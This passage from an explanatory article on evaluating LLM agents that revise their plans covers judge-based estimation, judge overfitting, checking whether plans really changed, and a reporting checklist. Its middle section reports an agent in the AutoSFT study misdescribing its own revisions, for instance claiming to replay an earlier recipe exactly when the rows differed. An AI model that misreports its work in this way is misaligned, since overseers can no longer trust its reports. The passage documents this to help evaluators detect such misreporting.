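Suppose 60% of 200 labelled revised plans are right, and the judge accepts 80% of that sample and 82% of all revised plans. The labelled sample was slightly harder than average, so the estimate moves up. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For a judge with the error rates above, it would be about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 61%. If the judge is no better than guessing, λ falls to zero and only the labels affect the estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, this method identified the better model but overstated its lead, at about 14 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human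 Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method assume a fixed sampling scheme, so an evaluator shouldn't use earlier results to choose the next plan to label.

The labelled plans also have to be separate from those used to develop the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

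The best use of a small labelling budget in a replanning study is probably to have people grade the first and final plans for the same randomly chosen tasks, without telling them which plan came first. Their grades give a table of repairs and regressions, so the McNemar test applies again. The judge can then help extend the result to the remaining tasks.

### Checking that the plan really changed

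An agent's description of its revision is an unreliable record of what it did. The retail agent might report that it now excludes cancelled orders while running the same query as before. If its answer then changes for some other reason, an evaluator who relied on the report would wrongly attribute the change to excluding cancelled orders.

In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found several mismatches of this kind in a long run. Their agent, which used GPT-5.5, repeatedly revised a recipe for training a small model, a list of which examples to include and how often. The agent saw benchmark scores after each round, so the run does not test replanning without an answer key. But the researchers saved every recipe and classified each change by comparing the recipes directly.

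In round 19, the agent said it would return exactly to the best earlier weights, but it used the number of rows in each category as the weights, which raised one category's weight from 25 to 157. In round 24, it said it was exactly replaying round 9, its best round so far, but the new recipe lacked 599 of round 9's rows and contained 698 others. Over 33 rounds, the agent described its changes in 22 different ways, but it only adjusted the proportions of the same categories and never edited an example or wrote a new one.

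Comparing the recipes also revealed that the agent had repeated one by accident. In round 15, it changed only the random seed and recreated round 9's recipe exactly. Round 9 scored 67.8% and 40.0% on the two benchmarks, while round 15 scored 66.2% and 37.5%. Round 9 had beaten round 1 by 2.3 and 2.7 points, but round 15 beat round 1 by only 0.7 and 0.2, so most of the apparent progress may have been luck. One repeated pair gives only a rough idea of the noise.

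An evaluator can compare versions of a written plan by their steps, then their queries or code, and then their results. A reworded step that leads to the same query doesn't count as a revision, and if two different queries return the same rows, the difference between them can't explain a change in the answer.

Before each round, the full AutoSFT system must also record the planned change, the earlier round it will compare against, the expected direction of the score, and a more specific effect that would show the change working. A round cannot start without this record. Afterwards, the system checks the score and the specific effect separately. In the revenue task, for example, excluding cancelled orders should lower the totals of regions that had cancellations and leave the others unchanged. If the final answer improves but the totals have not changed in this way, something else caused the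 improvement.

### A minimal reporting checklist

A study that claims a gain from replanning should report at least the following:

1. The stopping rule and the maximum number of rounds, with a statement that they were fixed before scoring, and everything in the loop that had access to correct answers.
2. The accuracy of every version, the numbers of repairs and regressions, and an exact paired test.
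3. The share of tasks on which the loop ran, and the share on which the plan, the query and the result changed.
4. The result of fresh attempts at equal cost and, if the study credits the content of the critiques, of placebo critiques.
5. For any model used as a judge, its TPR and FPR on first and revised plans separately, with confidence intervals, the number of labels, and how the labelled plans were chosen.
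6. Whether the planner, the critic and the judge are the same model or come from the same family.
7. Any changes to the prompts or the design made after seeing results on the test tasks, and the score on tasks that played no part in those changes.
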